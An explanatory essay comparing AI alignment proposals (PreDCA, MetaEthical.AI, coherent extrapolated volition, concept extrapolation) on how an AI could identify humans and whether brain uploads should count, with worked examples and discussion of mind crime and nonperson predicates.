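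He has an answer for people who doubt that a computer could model human judgement. If people judge by means of "hidden superpowers of carbon atoms", the AI will find that it can't predict them, and the attempt will fail early, visibly and without harm. That is a reasonable safeguard in case Cao is right to worry that no other material can do what a brain does. It wouldn't detect the extra ingredient that Searle and Block had in mind, but this matters less here than for uploads, because the AI would use the model only to learn what the living Ada wants.

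### Which programs the world runs

Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA, replaces the word "human" with mathematics as far as possible. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. An AI that followed it would do the following:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, work out which programs are running.
2. Work out which of those programs are agents and what each of them wants.
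3. Find the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, which Kosoy calls its *precursors*.
4. Sort the precursors into kinds, and reject the hypothesis if they include an agent that the AI's real history shouldn't contain.
5. Combine the wishes of the human precursors and act on the result.

The first two steps rely on a theory from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which Kosoy and Appel developed partly to deal with changes of ontology like the one that confused the diamond-making AI. In this theory, value attaches to computations instead of physical objects. One hypothesis may describe matter as atoms and another as quantum fields, but both refer to the same list of programs. For an AI that makes diamonds, the relevant programs would be simulations of the physics that its makers used to define "diamond". For an AI that serves people, they would include the programs that people's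 brains run.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about every program's output and the state of the physical world. An operation called the *bridge transform* then identifies which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. If the program for Ada's choice of drink had output "coffee", there would be a different cup on her table. Putnam's rock would have gone through the same states whatever her program had output, so labelling those states doesn't make the rock run it.

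The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose an AI has no idea which, but believes that the colour of a lamp depends on the output. If the output is 0, the lamp is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If the output is 1, it is green with probability 0.3 and red with probability 0.7. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for green and 0.1 for red, or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the AI can give to the program not running, so it must give a probability of at least 0.6 to the program running.

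The bridge transform never puts an upper limit below 1 on the probability that a program is running. An AI using it can be certain that a program is running but can't rule one out, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on that program. This helps an AI that starts with a coarse model of Ada's brain. If the molecules depend on programs' outputs only through the neurons' firing, adding them to the model doesn't change which programs the AI finds. If the molecules carry further information, the finer model can reveal programs that the coarse one missed, but it still includes every program the coarse one established.

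The theory needs an unusual kind of uncertainty about what programs output. An AI that is sure 2 + 2 is 4 can't meaningfully consider a world in which it came out as 5, so it would always conclude that the universe is running 2 + 2. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform counts more or less every program as running all the time, which brings back the problem of the rock. *Infra-Bayesian* beliefs avoid this by using sets of probability distributions, which can leave an AI completely undecided between outputs. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that she and her colleagues developed the approach for learners that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An AI that is part of the universe is such a learner, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

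The one-sided answer also restricts what an agent can want. Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case that their beliefs allow. Such an agent could never rule out that a given program was already running, so it would have no reason to prevent a program it thought was bad. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse. If an agent cares only about the experience of a red room and the experience of a green room, then having both experiences must be the best outcome and having neither must be the worst.

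People don't think like this. Ada might well prefer an empty universe to one containing only torture. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She has since called this the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. This is a serious problem for PreDCA because an AI that can't represent some of Ada's strongest wishes can't act on them, even if it finds her.

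### Which programs want something

Most running programs aren't agents. Kosoy looks for agents by comparing what a program does with what a random policy would do, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every situation. She starts from a candidate *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. The program's score for that function, in bits, is

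g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the program).

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power.

Suppose Ada decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and over ten days she takes it exactly when it rains. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten such decisions. If a random policy is equally likely to produce any of them, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the weather as well as she does. Her score for the utility function "match the umbrella to the weather" is therefore 10 bits.

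She scores just as well on the function "make exactly these ten decisions". A function like this could be written for anyone, so everyone would score 10 bits however they behaved. To prevent this, Kosoy subtracts the length of the shortest description of the utility function. If the weather rule takes 4 bits to describe, its score falls to 6. If the weather was irregular, listing the ten decisions takes about 10 bits, so the list scores about 0. Each extra bit doubles a function's odds, so the AI would favour the weather rule over the list by 64 to 1.

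The measure allows for human mistakes. If Ada forgets her umbrella on one wet day, eleven sequences do at least as well as hers (the perfect one and the ten with a single mistake), so her score falls to about 6.5 bits, or 2.5 after the subtraction. The weather rule still beats the list by about 6 to 1. Kosoy expects a person's utility function to be somewhat ambiguous when the score is low, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously.

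One critic noticed that this could go wrong over a lifetime, because Ada makes an enormous number of choices while a complete description of her brain has a fixed length. Eventually, the function "do exactly what this brain would do" would beat any simpler account of what she wants, because it never gets a choice wrong. The AI would then conclude that she wants to be exactly as she is, mistakes included. The objection assumes that random policies are equally likely to make any sequence of choices. Kosoy and Appel suggest making simple policies more likely instead. The policy of copying Ada's brain would then turn up about as often as expected from the length of its description, so its score shouldn't much exceed that length. This seems to answer the objection, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a random policy.

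### Precursors and users

An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy that would have prevented the AI from existing. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor, and so is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens may also be precursors, if they could have invaded in time. Someone whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor.

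Kosoy noticed a gap in this definition. If a hypothesis specifies that the engineer builds the AI, supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and the mathematics gives no usable result. Kosoy suggests also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in the hope that some of them leave open whether the engineer builds the AI.

The AI must then classify the precursors. It should classify humans as benign, and cats and other creatures in its past as irrelevant. There is a third class, malign precursors, because a superintelligence elsewhere could, in principle, simulate the AI's surroundings. If "I am in that simulation" is a simpler hypothesis than the truth, the AI may come to believe it, and the simulators would then be its precursors. Kosoy would reject any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

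To tell these classes apart, she originally proposed using the intelligence score, estimates of each agent's computing resources, whatever is known about other AIs, and "a very rough neuroscience-based model of humans". She admitted that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. PreDCA therefore initially defined a precursor precisely but only sketched a criterion for being human.

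If the classifier works, the AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors as they were before it existed. It can't gain anything by changing what people want, since only their earlier wishes count. But the precursors also include dead people such as Ada's great-grandmother, who could have prevented the AI by acting differently. Kosoy notes that the test might pick out every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

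For an AI that should serve only its users, she proposed looking for the precursor in closest causal contact with it. The AI would calculate how much information about an agent's actions would reach its sensors, and how soon, if the agent acted at random. It would also calculate how much information about its own actions would reach the agent, and how soon, if the AI acted at random. Someone sitting at the AI's screen receives nearly everything it outputs and can respond within moments. Ada's great-grandmother doesn't qualify, and Ada qualifies only while she is using the AI. A rule unrelated to being human therefore determines whether PreDCA serves one person or billions.

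### Soto's objections and Kosoy's replies

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, wrote a sympathetic critique and discussed it with Kosoy. He doubted that a model of human cognition would help much with classification. The model would have to be very precise, because simulators could resemble humans in every respect it covered. Because the AI identifies agents as programs, its makers could specify only the computational properties of human thought. To describe physical properties, such as living neurons, they would have to solve ontology identification. Doing so would also give the AI another *proxy*, a stand-in for what its makers care about that other things could also satisfy.

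Kosoy replied that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. In her revised version, every agent in close enough causal contact with the AI is a candidate user, and the AI rejects any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one candidate. She also conjectured that an AI and its user would come to agree about the world if they shared a universe, could each see what the other saw and started from similar assumptions. They would then also agree about who the user was. She hasn't proved this, and she acknowledged that the argument might be circular if it also required the two to want similar things from the start.

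Soto asked whether a simulator could arrange its simulated physics so that the simulator was in closer contact with the AI than the user was. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including how the user responds to the AI and how the AI responds in turn, so the simulator can't weaken the user's contact with the AI. Soto then suggested tiny changes inside the user's brain, where the AI might not notice them. Kosoy replied that if these changes slightly delayed the user's responses, the user would still be within the threshold.

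She was more concerned about a simulation that modelled the user so coarsely that the simulated user didn't register as an agent. Her tentative solutions were to define a "coarse-grained agent", or to hope that any model good enough to fool the AI would contain a real agent with similar wishes. Without the neuroscience, the AI no longer needs a theory of what makes a brain human, but it still has to recognise an agent in a simplified model, so the question of how much detail is enough remains.

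Soto's next objection was that the bridge transform finds the programs that the world contains *information* about, which needn't be the programs it runs. Suppose a program P tries to show that a set of axioms is consistent, and a program Q tries to derive a contradiction from them. If one succeeds, the other must fail. In a world where only P is running, a different output from Q would mean a different output from P, and so a different physical world. Q therefore seems to be running too.

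Soto illustrated the problem by imagining that Q simulates a room containing a person and a computer. The computer gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and Q outputs whether the person screamed. P's output determines Q's output, so must we conclude that a person exists wherever P is running?

Kosoy said no, because a room with a person in it involves many more computations than the one that reports a scream, including everything the person outputs throughout the process. A computer that runs only P contains only a single bit about the scream, so the bridge transform won't find a person there. Soto accepted this, and it seems to solve his example. But finding Ada then depends on how many of her computations a system has to contain, and Kosoy doesn't say how many.

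The theory also doesn't define how many copies of a computation are running. If two identical computers run the same program on the same inputs, the world contains no more information about the program's output than if only one ran it. Soto noted that this is a basic feature of the theory and that Kosoy has philosophical arguments for it. He was more worried that the AI would treat copies differently from the way the people it is trying to serve would. If Ada thinks that two people in pain is worse than one, an AI that can't count copies may misread her wishes, whether or not she is right about copies.

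Kosoy hopes to turn these informal arguments into theorems. She compares the problem to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every possible attack, given certain assumptions, even though there are too many attacks to list. Such theorems would give a much stronger guarantee than the other proposals offer, but she hasn't proved them yet. About a year after *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* appeared, she reviewed it and reported little progress on its open problems, though she still considered PreDCA the most promising alignment approach she knew of.

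### Reading values from a model of the brain

Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts with the brains already found. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, her introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku wrote the proposal as a computer program whose main function takes two inputs, a model of the world and a set of brain models. For each brain, it works roughly as follows:

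1. The AI looks for a *decision algorithm*, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, held with various degrees of confidence, and preferences. The algorithm must have the same structure as the brain's causal processes. It should also summarise the brain's behaviour briefly and make the person look as coherent and rational as the evidence allows, which philosophers call *charity*.
2. The AI works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. It begins with sensations, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds up other concepts from logical and causal combinations of them. Ada's concept of rain might, for example, refer to whatever causes a certain pattern of sights, sounds and damp feelings.
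3. It considers the ways in which Ada's thinking could continue. It gives more weight to those that better meet her own standards for making decisions, as long as they don't distort her values in unrelated ways.
4. It translates the resulting values into events in the world, so that it can compare Ada's with other people's, and looks for a compromise. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* compares this compromise to a centre of gravity.

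The first step is to decide which of the many computations in Ada's brain describes her, a question that Chalmers's account of implementation left open. Ku chooses the one that best combines brevity and charity with a matching causal structure. Like Chalmers, she considers how the brain would respond to every possible input.

Charity affects which wishes an AI attributes to a person. If Ada leaves her umbrella at home on a wet day, she may have wanted to stay dry and forgotten it, or she may not have minded getting wet. A charitable reading credits her with the aim that makes the rest of her behaviour sensible. But the less flattering reading is sometimes correct, and an AI that preferred rational explanations too strongly would attribute wishes to Ada that she doesn't have.

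A reader asked Ku whether she was assuming emulations of a few mature human beings, and she said more or less yes. She had imagined an oracle that knew the causal structure of the actual world, but thought whole-brain emulations would probably be enough. The evidence from worms and flies suggests that nobody is close to supplying either. Even with one of them, running the program would be infeasible. Ku says one quantity in it, the length of the shortest possible description, can't be computed exactly and would have to be approximated. The rest is computable in principle, but the running time might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

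She doesn't expect anyone to run the method as written. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a practical AI would make its best guess from "human-related data" rather than from direct measurements of brains. The brain model defines what the AI is trying to guess. This is a good reply to the complaint that the method needs impossible data, since people often estimate things they can't measure directly, but it doesn't help with choosing the brains. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* takes the ontology of the world as given, perhaps by an oracle or by a model that the AI has inferred, so someone or something else must divide the world into objects and decide which of them are human brains.

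### What each proposal needs to know about brains

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | PreDCA | MetaEthical.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI finds humans | By understanding what its makers meant | By testing which agents could have prevented it, then classifying them or looking for the user | It doesn't, because someone supplies the brains |
| What it must know about brains to find them | No more than ordinary people know | At first a rough model from neuroscience, later none | Does not apply |
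| How it learns what they want | By predicting their views after more knowledge and thought | By finding a simple goal that their policies serve well | By matching a decision algorithm to the brain's causal structure |
| People who died before the AI existed | Left out of the first round | Precursors, but not users | Included only if someone supplies their brains |
| Babies | Included | Included only if they could have prevented the AI | Not covered, since the method assumes adult brains |

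PreDCA needs the least neuroscience, but it relies heavily on the AI's model of the world. The AI has to know what Ada's program would output in situations she never meets, because her policy covers those too. If it has watched her for only a few years, it will need to understand something about how she works to work out those outputs. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

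Kosoy and Ku would also treat some pairs of systems differently. Ku might attribute different beliefs and values to two brains that would do the same things in every situation but work differently inside, because the decision algorithm she attributes to a brain has to match its causal structure. Kosoy says that if one program is an uploaded human, any program she knows to be functionally equivalent to it is one as well. This resembles input-output functionalism, although in her reply about the screaming person she counts everything the person outputs along the way. She has also argued that the full test isn't purely behavioural, because if an agent appears to use an outside computer to help it think, that computer must really be doing the calculations. How much of a mind's inner workings PreDCA would examine therefore depends on which intermediate steps count as outputs, which Kosoy has not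 yet specified.

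## Whether finding humans settles the status of uploads

An AI that correctly identifies every living human could still misclassify uploads. It can use the same test to classify an upload of Ada (case C), but success with living people is very weak evidence that the classification will be right. A test that works on Ada could even classify two identical uploads differently.

### The case for yes

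If the criterion is purely computational, the argument is short:

1. Something is human if it runs a certain kind of program.
2. Any program that is functionally equivalent to one of that kind is also of that kind.
3. An accurate upload of Ada runs a program functionally equivalent to the one her brain runs.
4. So the upload is human.

Vanessa Kosoy accepts step 2 for uploaded humans, and her method for finding programs ignores what runs them. In her AXRP interview, she explains how an agent could use it to find itself. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines its own program receiving the sight of a red room and considers two possible outputs, lifting the left hand and lifting the right. If the world would look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will be there, seeing the red room. An upload with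 a robot arm could pass this test as easily as Ada.

Another advantage of a mathematical criterion is that it should still apply where ordinary concepts break down. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that human concepts are collections of features that usually occur together, so the concepts can break down when those features stop occurring together. They exempt only concepts that people can state mathematically, such as prime numbers, which will still be prime after a revolution in physics. If Kosoy completes her definition, C's status should follow from it and the facts about C's program, leaving nothing for the builders to decide.

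The argument is valid, but steps 1 and 3 need support. Step 3 depends on unfinished neuroscience. Step 1 is the builders' choice, and although a mathematical definition won't break down later, it can be wrong from the start. If they define "human" as a kind of program, C may well be human by that definition, but that doesn't make it human in the sense they meant when they decided to build an AI that serves humans.

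### What living humans can't show

All ordinary living people have both a human body and a human mental organisation, so a test for one will give the same results as a test for the other until somebody builds an upload.

To see how little the known examples help, let *b* be 1 for a being with a living human body and brain, and 0 otherwise. Let *c* be 1 for a being with the mental organisation of a human, and 0 otherwise. An AI could calculate the score

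h = w × b + (1 − w) × c,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, and count anything that scores at least 0.5 as human. Ada scores 1 and a rock scores 0, whatever *w* is. Her upload scores 1 − *w*, so it passes if *w* is 0.5 or less. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, uses a similar sum for a robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. It could sort them by colour, shape or any mixture of the two and never make a mistake, until it met a blue cube.

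More examples of ordinary people don't help the AI work out which test its makers meant. Suppose it begins by thinking that the biological and computational tests are equally likely. Under either test, the next ordinary person is certain to count as human, so the two tests are still equally likely after eight billion people.

Some living humans, such as patients who have permanently lost the capacity for thought, seem to have the biology without the organisation, so they score *w*. If the builders label these patients human, *w* must be at least 0.5, which seems to exclude uploads unless *w* is exactly 0.5. But the builders might have meant that either feature is enough, in which case both the patients and uploads would count. So even agreement about the hardest cases among living humans wouldn't settle whether uploads count.

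When the training examples fit several rules, a learning system's built-in biases determine which one it learns. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass, which might learn only to tell white from green because that is simpler. They also cite an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. A human face is much easier to detect than the organisation of a brain, so a bias toward simple rules could lead a system to identify humans by their faces, a criterion nobody would defend.

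An AI that learns from human writing would also find stories and arguments about uploads. These would be useful evidence of what people think, but people disagree, so the AI would still need a way to decide whose opinion determines the meaning of "human".

### Identifying marks

A feature can reliably identify humans without being what makes them human, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. Franklin and colleagues illustrate this with the changing definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI still using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Once medicine had separated these features, the definition generally shifted to brain death, and it may have to shift again if anyone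 learns to rebuild a brain.

The other medical example is an image classifier that seemed good at detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was useless for finding undiagnosed patients.

The two mistakes differ in whether anyone can check the answer independently. Doctors can check whether a lung has collapsed without using the classifier. But once a heart could keep beating after the brain had died, no test could show whether death was the loss of the heartbeat or of the brain, so people had to decide which mattered. The upload case looks more like the case of death, because the builders have no independent way to check a human criterion against C. They can't test whether living tissue is only a sign of the organisation that matters, or the organisation is only a sign of a human body.

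Marks also become less reliable when people have a reason to fake them. Franklin and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. If passing as human gave a program influence over a powerful AI, the program's owner would have a strong reason to train it to pass. A behavioural test that works well today might then fail because the AI relied on it.

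### Criteria that depend on history

Some criteria treat identical uploads differently. One is Kosoy's test for precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Suppose an AI starts running in 2065, and people or machines make four uploads of Ada from the same scan:

| Upload | Precursor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2061 and runs a power station | Yes | It could have cut off the AI's power |
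| Starts in 2061 on a sealed server that can't send any signal | No | Nothing it did could have affected the AI |
| Starts in 2070 on the AI's orders | No | It owes its existence to the AI |
| Starts in 2070 under a plan that the AI couldn't affect | No | It began too late to prevent the AI |

All four run the same program and may have equally rich mental lives. The test also excludes biological children born after 2065. It is not a theory of what makes someone human, so an upload's failure to pass is little evidence about what the upload is.

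Kosoy's method identifies agents with programs, and Ada's program was already running before 2065. If an exact upload made in 2070 counts as the same program receiving new inputs, the AI already serves the wishes the upload had before 2065, because those were Ada's. The AI ignores any wishes the upload forms later, but it ignores Ada's later wishes too, so on this reading being an upload is no disadvantage. A digital person who wasn't copied from anyone, or an upload that engineers had heavily edited, would have no earlier self whose wishes the AI serves.

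The upload at the power station could cause a worse problem. If the AI's classifier were confident that this upload was not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, Kosoy's original rule would make the AI reject the true account of its own history. Classifying the upload as an earlier AI would avoid this, but then its wishes wouldn't count. Builders using this method would therefore need to think about uploads even if they didn't intend to consult any.

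### Thresholds and coarse emulations

A criterion can also miss an upload because the emulation is coarse. On Kosoy's measure of how well someone pursues a goal, Ada scores 6 bits if she makes ten correct umbrella decisions and about 2.5 if one of the ten is wrong. A coarse upload that got two wrong would score about 0.2. If the AI ignored anything below 2 bits, it would recognise Ada with one mistake but not her upload. It would also miss Ada herself if she had flu and made two mistakes.

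Watching the upload for longer helps. If it makes 20 mistakes in 100 days, only about one random policy in 1.8 billion would do as well, so its score is about 27 bits. But a machine that checks the weather and takes the umbrella whenever it rains would score 96 bits. A threshold on this score can separate systems that pursue goals from those that don't, but other evidence would be needed to separate humans from simple machines like this one.

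Criteria based on neural detail have a similar problem. A test that looks for individual neurons would miss an emulation that modelled small columns of neurons, even if that level of detail preserved everything people care about. Requiring less detail would admit that emulation but might also admit programs that resemble Ada only roughly. Testing on living people doesn't show how much detail to require, because all of them have neurons.

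### Five cases under four criteria

The table applies four criteria to the five cases. The biological criterion requires a living human organism with a living brain. The fine computational criterion requires something running a human mental organisation, down to neurons, synapses and anything smaller that proves to matter. The behavioural criterion requires a system that would respond as a human might in any situation. The precursor criterion applies Kosoy's test, then uses a classifier to pick out the humans.

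| Case | Biological | Fine computational | Behavioural | Precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she could have prevented the AI |
| B: Ada with devices for neurons | Disputed | Yes, if the devices are accurate | Yes | As for A |
| C: her upload | No | Yes, if detailed enough | Yes, with suitable inputs and outputs | Depends on its history and the classifier |
| D: a program trained to imitate her | No | No | Not today, but yes if perfect | Disputed |
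| E: a stored scan | No | No, because nothing is running | No | No |

The biological answer for B depends on which part of Ada has to be alive. Her body is a living human organism, but her brain has no living neurons. The criterion "has a living human body" would include her, but "has a living human brain" would not. Both criteria work for everyone alive today, so builders could easily choose one without noticing that they had made a decision about B.

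For C, the fine-grained computational answer depends on whether implementing a computational organisation requires a separate physical region for each part, as Chalmers's definition did before he revised it. The behavioural answer can depend on speed, because an upload running a thousand times too slowly would fail an ordinary conversation even though its eventual answers would be normal.

The precursor answer for D is disputed, partly because Kosoy hasn't specified which intermediate computations have to match. If none have to, a perfect imitation of Ada counts as human whenever her upload does. D could also be a precursor without being human, since a program that existed early enough could have interfered with the AI. The classifier might then treat D as an earlier AI and ignore its wishes.

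E fails the computational test because a description of a program isn't a running program. The scan records how Ada's brain would work out an answer to a new question, but it doesn't contain the answer. So if her program's answer had been different, the scan on the disk would be the same. The scan may contain traces of her past choices, as her diary would, but these are evidence that Ada existed and don't make the scan a second person. Someone could still argue that E deserves protection because running it would produce C, but none of the four criteria covers what something could become.

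### Writing the answer in

The builders could add a rule that uploads count, or that they don't. Other people could then read the rule and object before anyone switched the AI on, which is better than letting the answer depend on accidental wording. But the rule needs a definition of "upload" that includes a good emulation, excludes an imitation, and keeps working when the AI's model of the world changes. The builders would also impose their own answer to an unresolved question on everyone else.

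Some people think the answer is a matter of definition. One opponent of uploading argued in an online discussion that software can't be human, just as a simulated piece of wood that undergoes simulated burning still isn't wood. The opponent had first argued that people are mostly defined by needs such as hunger and thirst, which an upload would lack. When others pointed out that engineers could simulate those needs too, the opponent agreed that such an upload would probably want what humans want, but now relied only on the definition to deny that it was human.

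The opponent also imagined simulating every human and then killing all the originals, and thought this would destroy humanity. A critic replied that it depends on what we value about humanity. Growing from 18 to 80 also destroys some things and preserves others, and we don't usually treat it as a death. The comparison is imperfect, since growing old doesn't require killing anyone. But the critic is right that the builders have to decide what they want to preserve, and they can't settle that by defining "human".

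They could at least write separate rules for whom the AI must protect and whose wishes it should follow. The first rule could cover anything with Ada's organisation, even if the second left the status of uploads undecided.

### Extending the concept cautiously

Armstrong and his colleagues would rather have the AI recognise when a concept has stopped giving clear answers. They call this breakdown *model splintering*. When the breakdown also makes the AI's goal unclear, Armstrong and Gorman call it *value splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* is the skill of extending a concept to a new situation. An extreme example, from a series of posts also called *Concept Extrapolation*, is defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

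To apply the method to uploads, the AI could keep its original examples of humans and look for all the simple, natural rules that fit them. When it considers a new kind of being, it would check whether those rules all classify it the same way. If they do, it would proceed. If they don't, as with the biological and computational rules for C, it would ask for guidance or choose an action acceptable under both.

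The following made-up values show what such caution can achieve:

| Action | Value if biology is essential | Value if organisation is enough | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the upload | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| Keep it running but ignore its wishes | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Keep it running and follow its wishes equally | −10 | 0 | −10 |

An AI that chooses by comparing worst cases won't delete the upload, because saving some electricity isn't worth the risk of killing someone. It doesn't need a theory of consciousness to reach this conclusion. But the other two actions are tied under this rule. Caution works when one mistake is much worse than the other, but not for deciding whose wishes count, because including a being that shouldn't have a say takes influence away from those who should.

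Which concepts are cautious depends on the task. Taylor (2016) lists as an open problem how to train classifiers with "conservative concepts", which exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. Excluding edge cases is sensible for an AI that has to make something, since it will stick to clear examples, but it is reckless for an AI that has to avoid harming humans. A conservative concept of "human" would almost certainly exclude uploads.

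Another option is to avoid creating the hard cases. In the post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong warns that closely related terms start to mean different things in situations morally far from our own. The post begins with a quotation about the Ood, a fictional species that a character describes as born to be slaves. Among humans, enslaving people and frustrating their wishes go together, but an upload edited to enjoy obedience could be enslaved without having its wishes frustrated. An AI could refuse to make such beings, or any uploads, until people had thought about them more. However, it couldn't easily stop others from making them without taking a great deal of control, and a delay would harm anyone who was dying and wanted to be uploaded.

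Asking people for guidance may not be enough either. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed from preferences that are undefined. If the builders already had a view about uploads and forgot to write it down, the AI could ask them. If they had no view, their answer might depend on how the AI put the question. In Armstrong's example, Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. The concept of honour has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, revenge and much else, and Homer probably couldn't have said which he meant, because he had never needed to choose.

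The order in which the AI extends a concept can also matter. One argument about personal identity goes from replacing neurons gradually to replacing them all at once, and then to scanning a brain and running the copy. An AI might find each step natural and conclude that the running copy is human because someone whose neurons were all replaced at once is. But it could have started with "has a living human brain" and rejected the person with replaced neurons. Armstrong therefore suggests comparing a new concept directly with the original examples, not only with the previous version of the concept. This would show that the examples never supported the choice the AI made along the way.

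Concept extrapolation explains well when an AI should stop and notice a problem, but it is less helpful about what to do next. Franklin and colleagues say that the extended concept should preserve as much of the original meaning as possible, but the disagreement about C is over which part of the meaning to preserve. The AI may also fail to notice the problem. One critic of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that measures of uncertainty prevent many failures but can't be expected to catch every bad situation in advance.

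### Leaving the decision to existing humans

The AI could instead do whatever existing humans would decide about uploads after enough thought. This seems attractive because the builders wouldn't have to decide whether uploads count as human, but they would still have to specify which existing beings count as humans to consult, which is another version of the same question.

Let H₀ be the first group of deciders and let D(H) be the group that H would choose to include after reflection. The AI starts with H₀, moves to D(H₀), and can repeat this step until the group stops changing. But different first groups may lead to different final groups.

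Suppose there are 60 biological humans and 40 uploads, each with one vote. After reflection, 18 of the biological humans and all 40 uploads would vote to include uploads. If the AI consults only the biological humans, the measure gets 18 votes out of 60 and fails. If it consults everyone, the measure gets 58 votes out of 100 and passes. Both results confirm the AI's initial choice of group, so neither is evidence that the choice was right. Yudkowsky's proposal weighs the strength and clarity of wishes instead of just counting votes, but it also needs a list of whose wishes to weigh.

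The problem is less serious if the AI makes its first choice before any uploads exist. The biological, computational and behavioural tests all identify ordinary living adults, so builders could use any of them to choose most of the first group. They would still have to decide about infants, people with severe brain damage and cryonics patients, and the first group might later refuse to admit uploads for selfish reasons. But the builders wouldn't be excluding uploads who were already asking for a say.

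People also disagree about how much deferral can achieve. Soto (2022) reports in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that Kosoy is pessimistic about trying to delegate such decisions to future humanity. She expects some of the future to become fixed whatever we do, and wants to understand agency and preferences so that we fix it as well as possible. Soto expects people's preferences to include leaving decisions to later generations, so the result needn't be narrow. He still worries that the AI would build in our civilisation's quirks along with its considered values. Either a dislike of uploads or an enthusiasm for them could be such a quirk.

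Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider this kind of lock-in a meaningful concern, because if Ada wants future people to be free to change their minds, serving Ada's wishes already includes giving them that freedom. This is a good answer for people who have such a wish, but it doesn't protect uploads if the people the AI consults are confident that uploads are only software and see no reason to leave the question open.

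An AI could show the circularity by trying several reasonable first groups. If groups with and without uploads would reach the same decision after reflection, the AI could act on it without having to choose between the groups. In the example with 100 voters, the groups would disagree, and the AI should tell its makers so. It could protect the uploads in the meantime, but somebody would still have to decide whether to count their votes.

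## What follows from counting uploads or leaving them out

Builders who have to decide whether uploads count can make two mistakes. They can exclude uploads who are persons, which harms those uploads, or they can give protection and influence to programs that aren't persons, which takes something away from everyone else.

If uploads are persons but the rules treat them as software, their owners can do almost anything to them. Gizmodo, reporting remarks by Anders Sandberg, lists copying, editing and instant erasure among the risks. It also asks whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time, since one that ran much more slowly couldn't take part in life outside the computer.

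Some of these harms have no close human equivalent. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes an emulation that risks its life, is destroyed and returns from a backup without its latest memories. He thinks this "partial death" seems less bad than an ordinary death, which permanently ends someone's experience and identity. But if an owner erased Ada's upload (case C) with no backup, that would be an ordinary death.

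### People inside a prediction

An AI might create such a being without anyone asking for an upload, if its model for predicting Ada were detailed enough to be a person. Yudkowsky left this problem open in 2004 and returned to it in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He pointed out that an AI tests many hypotheses and discards the ones that fail, so if the hypotheses are people, it could kill trillions of them in the course of learning.

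Nick Bostrom discusses this kind of harm, called *mind crime*, in his 2014 book. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret uses the term for creating vast numbers of digital minds in simulations, some of them suffering. An AI might do this to study human history, for example, by simulating it in detail.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that an AI applies to a program before running it. The test must return 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 means the program is definitely not a person and a 1 means only that it might be. An AI could use several such tests and run any program that gets a 0 from at least one.

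A test that always returned 1 would never endanger anyone, but it would prevent the AI from running anything. A useful test has to clear many programs, including some that predict people fairly well. It might clear a table of how often Ada drinks coffee but not a model of her neurons. Yudkowsky admitted he had no test that did more than the trivial one. Butnaru, a commenter, added that evaluating a program mustn't itself involve mind crime. Running the model for a minute to see whether it seems conscious would defeat the purpose.

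According to a reply in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, an AI left to work this out would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Yudkowsky thought the designers would need to understand only enough to recognise some processes that aren't conscious, though he suspected that in practice nobody can clear up only part of their confusion about consciousness.

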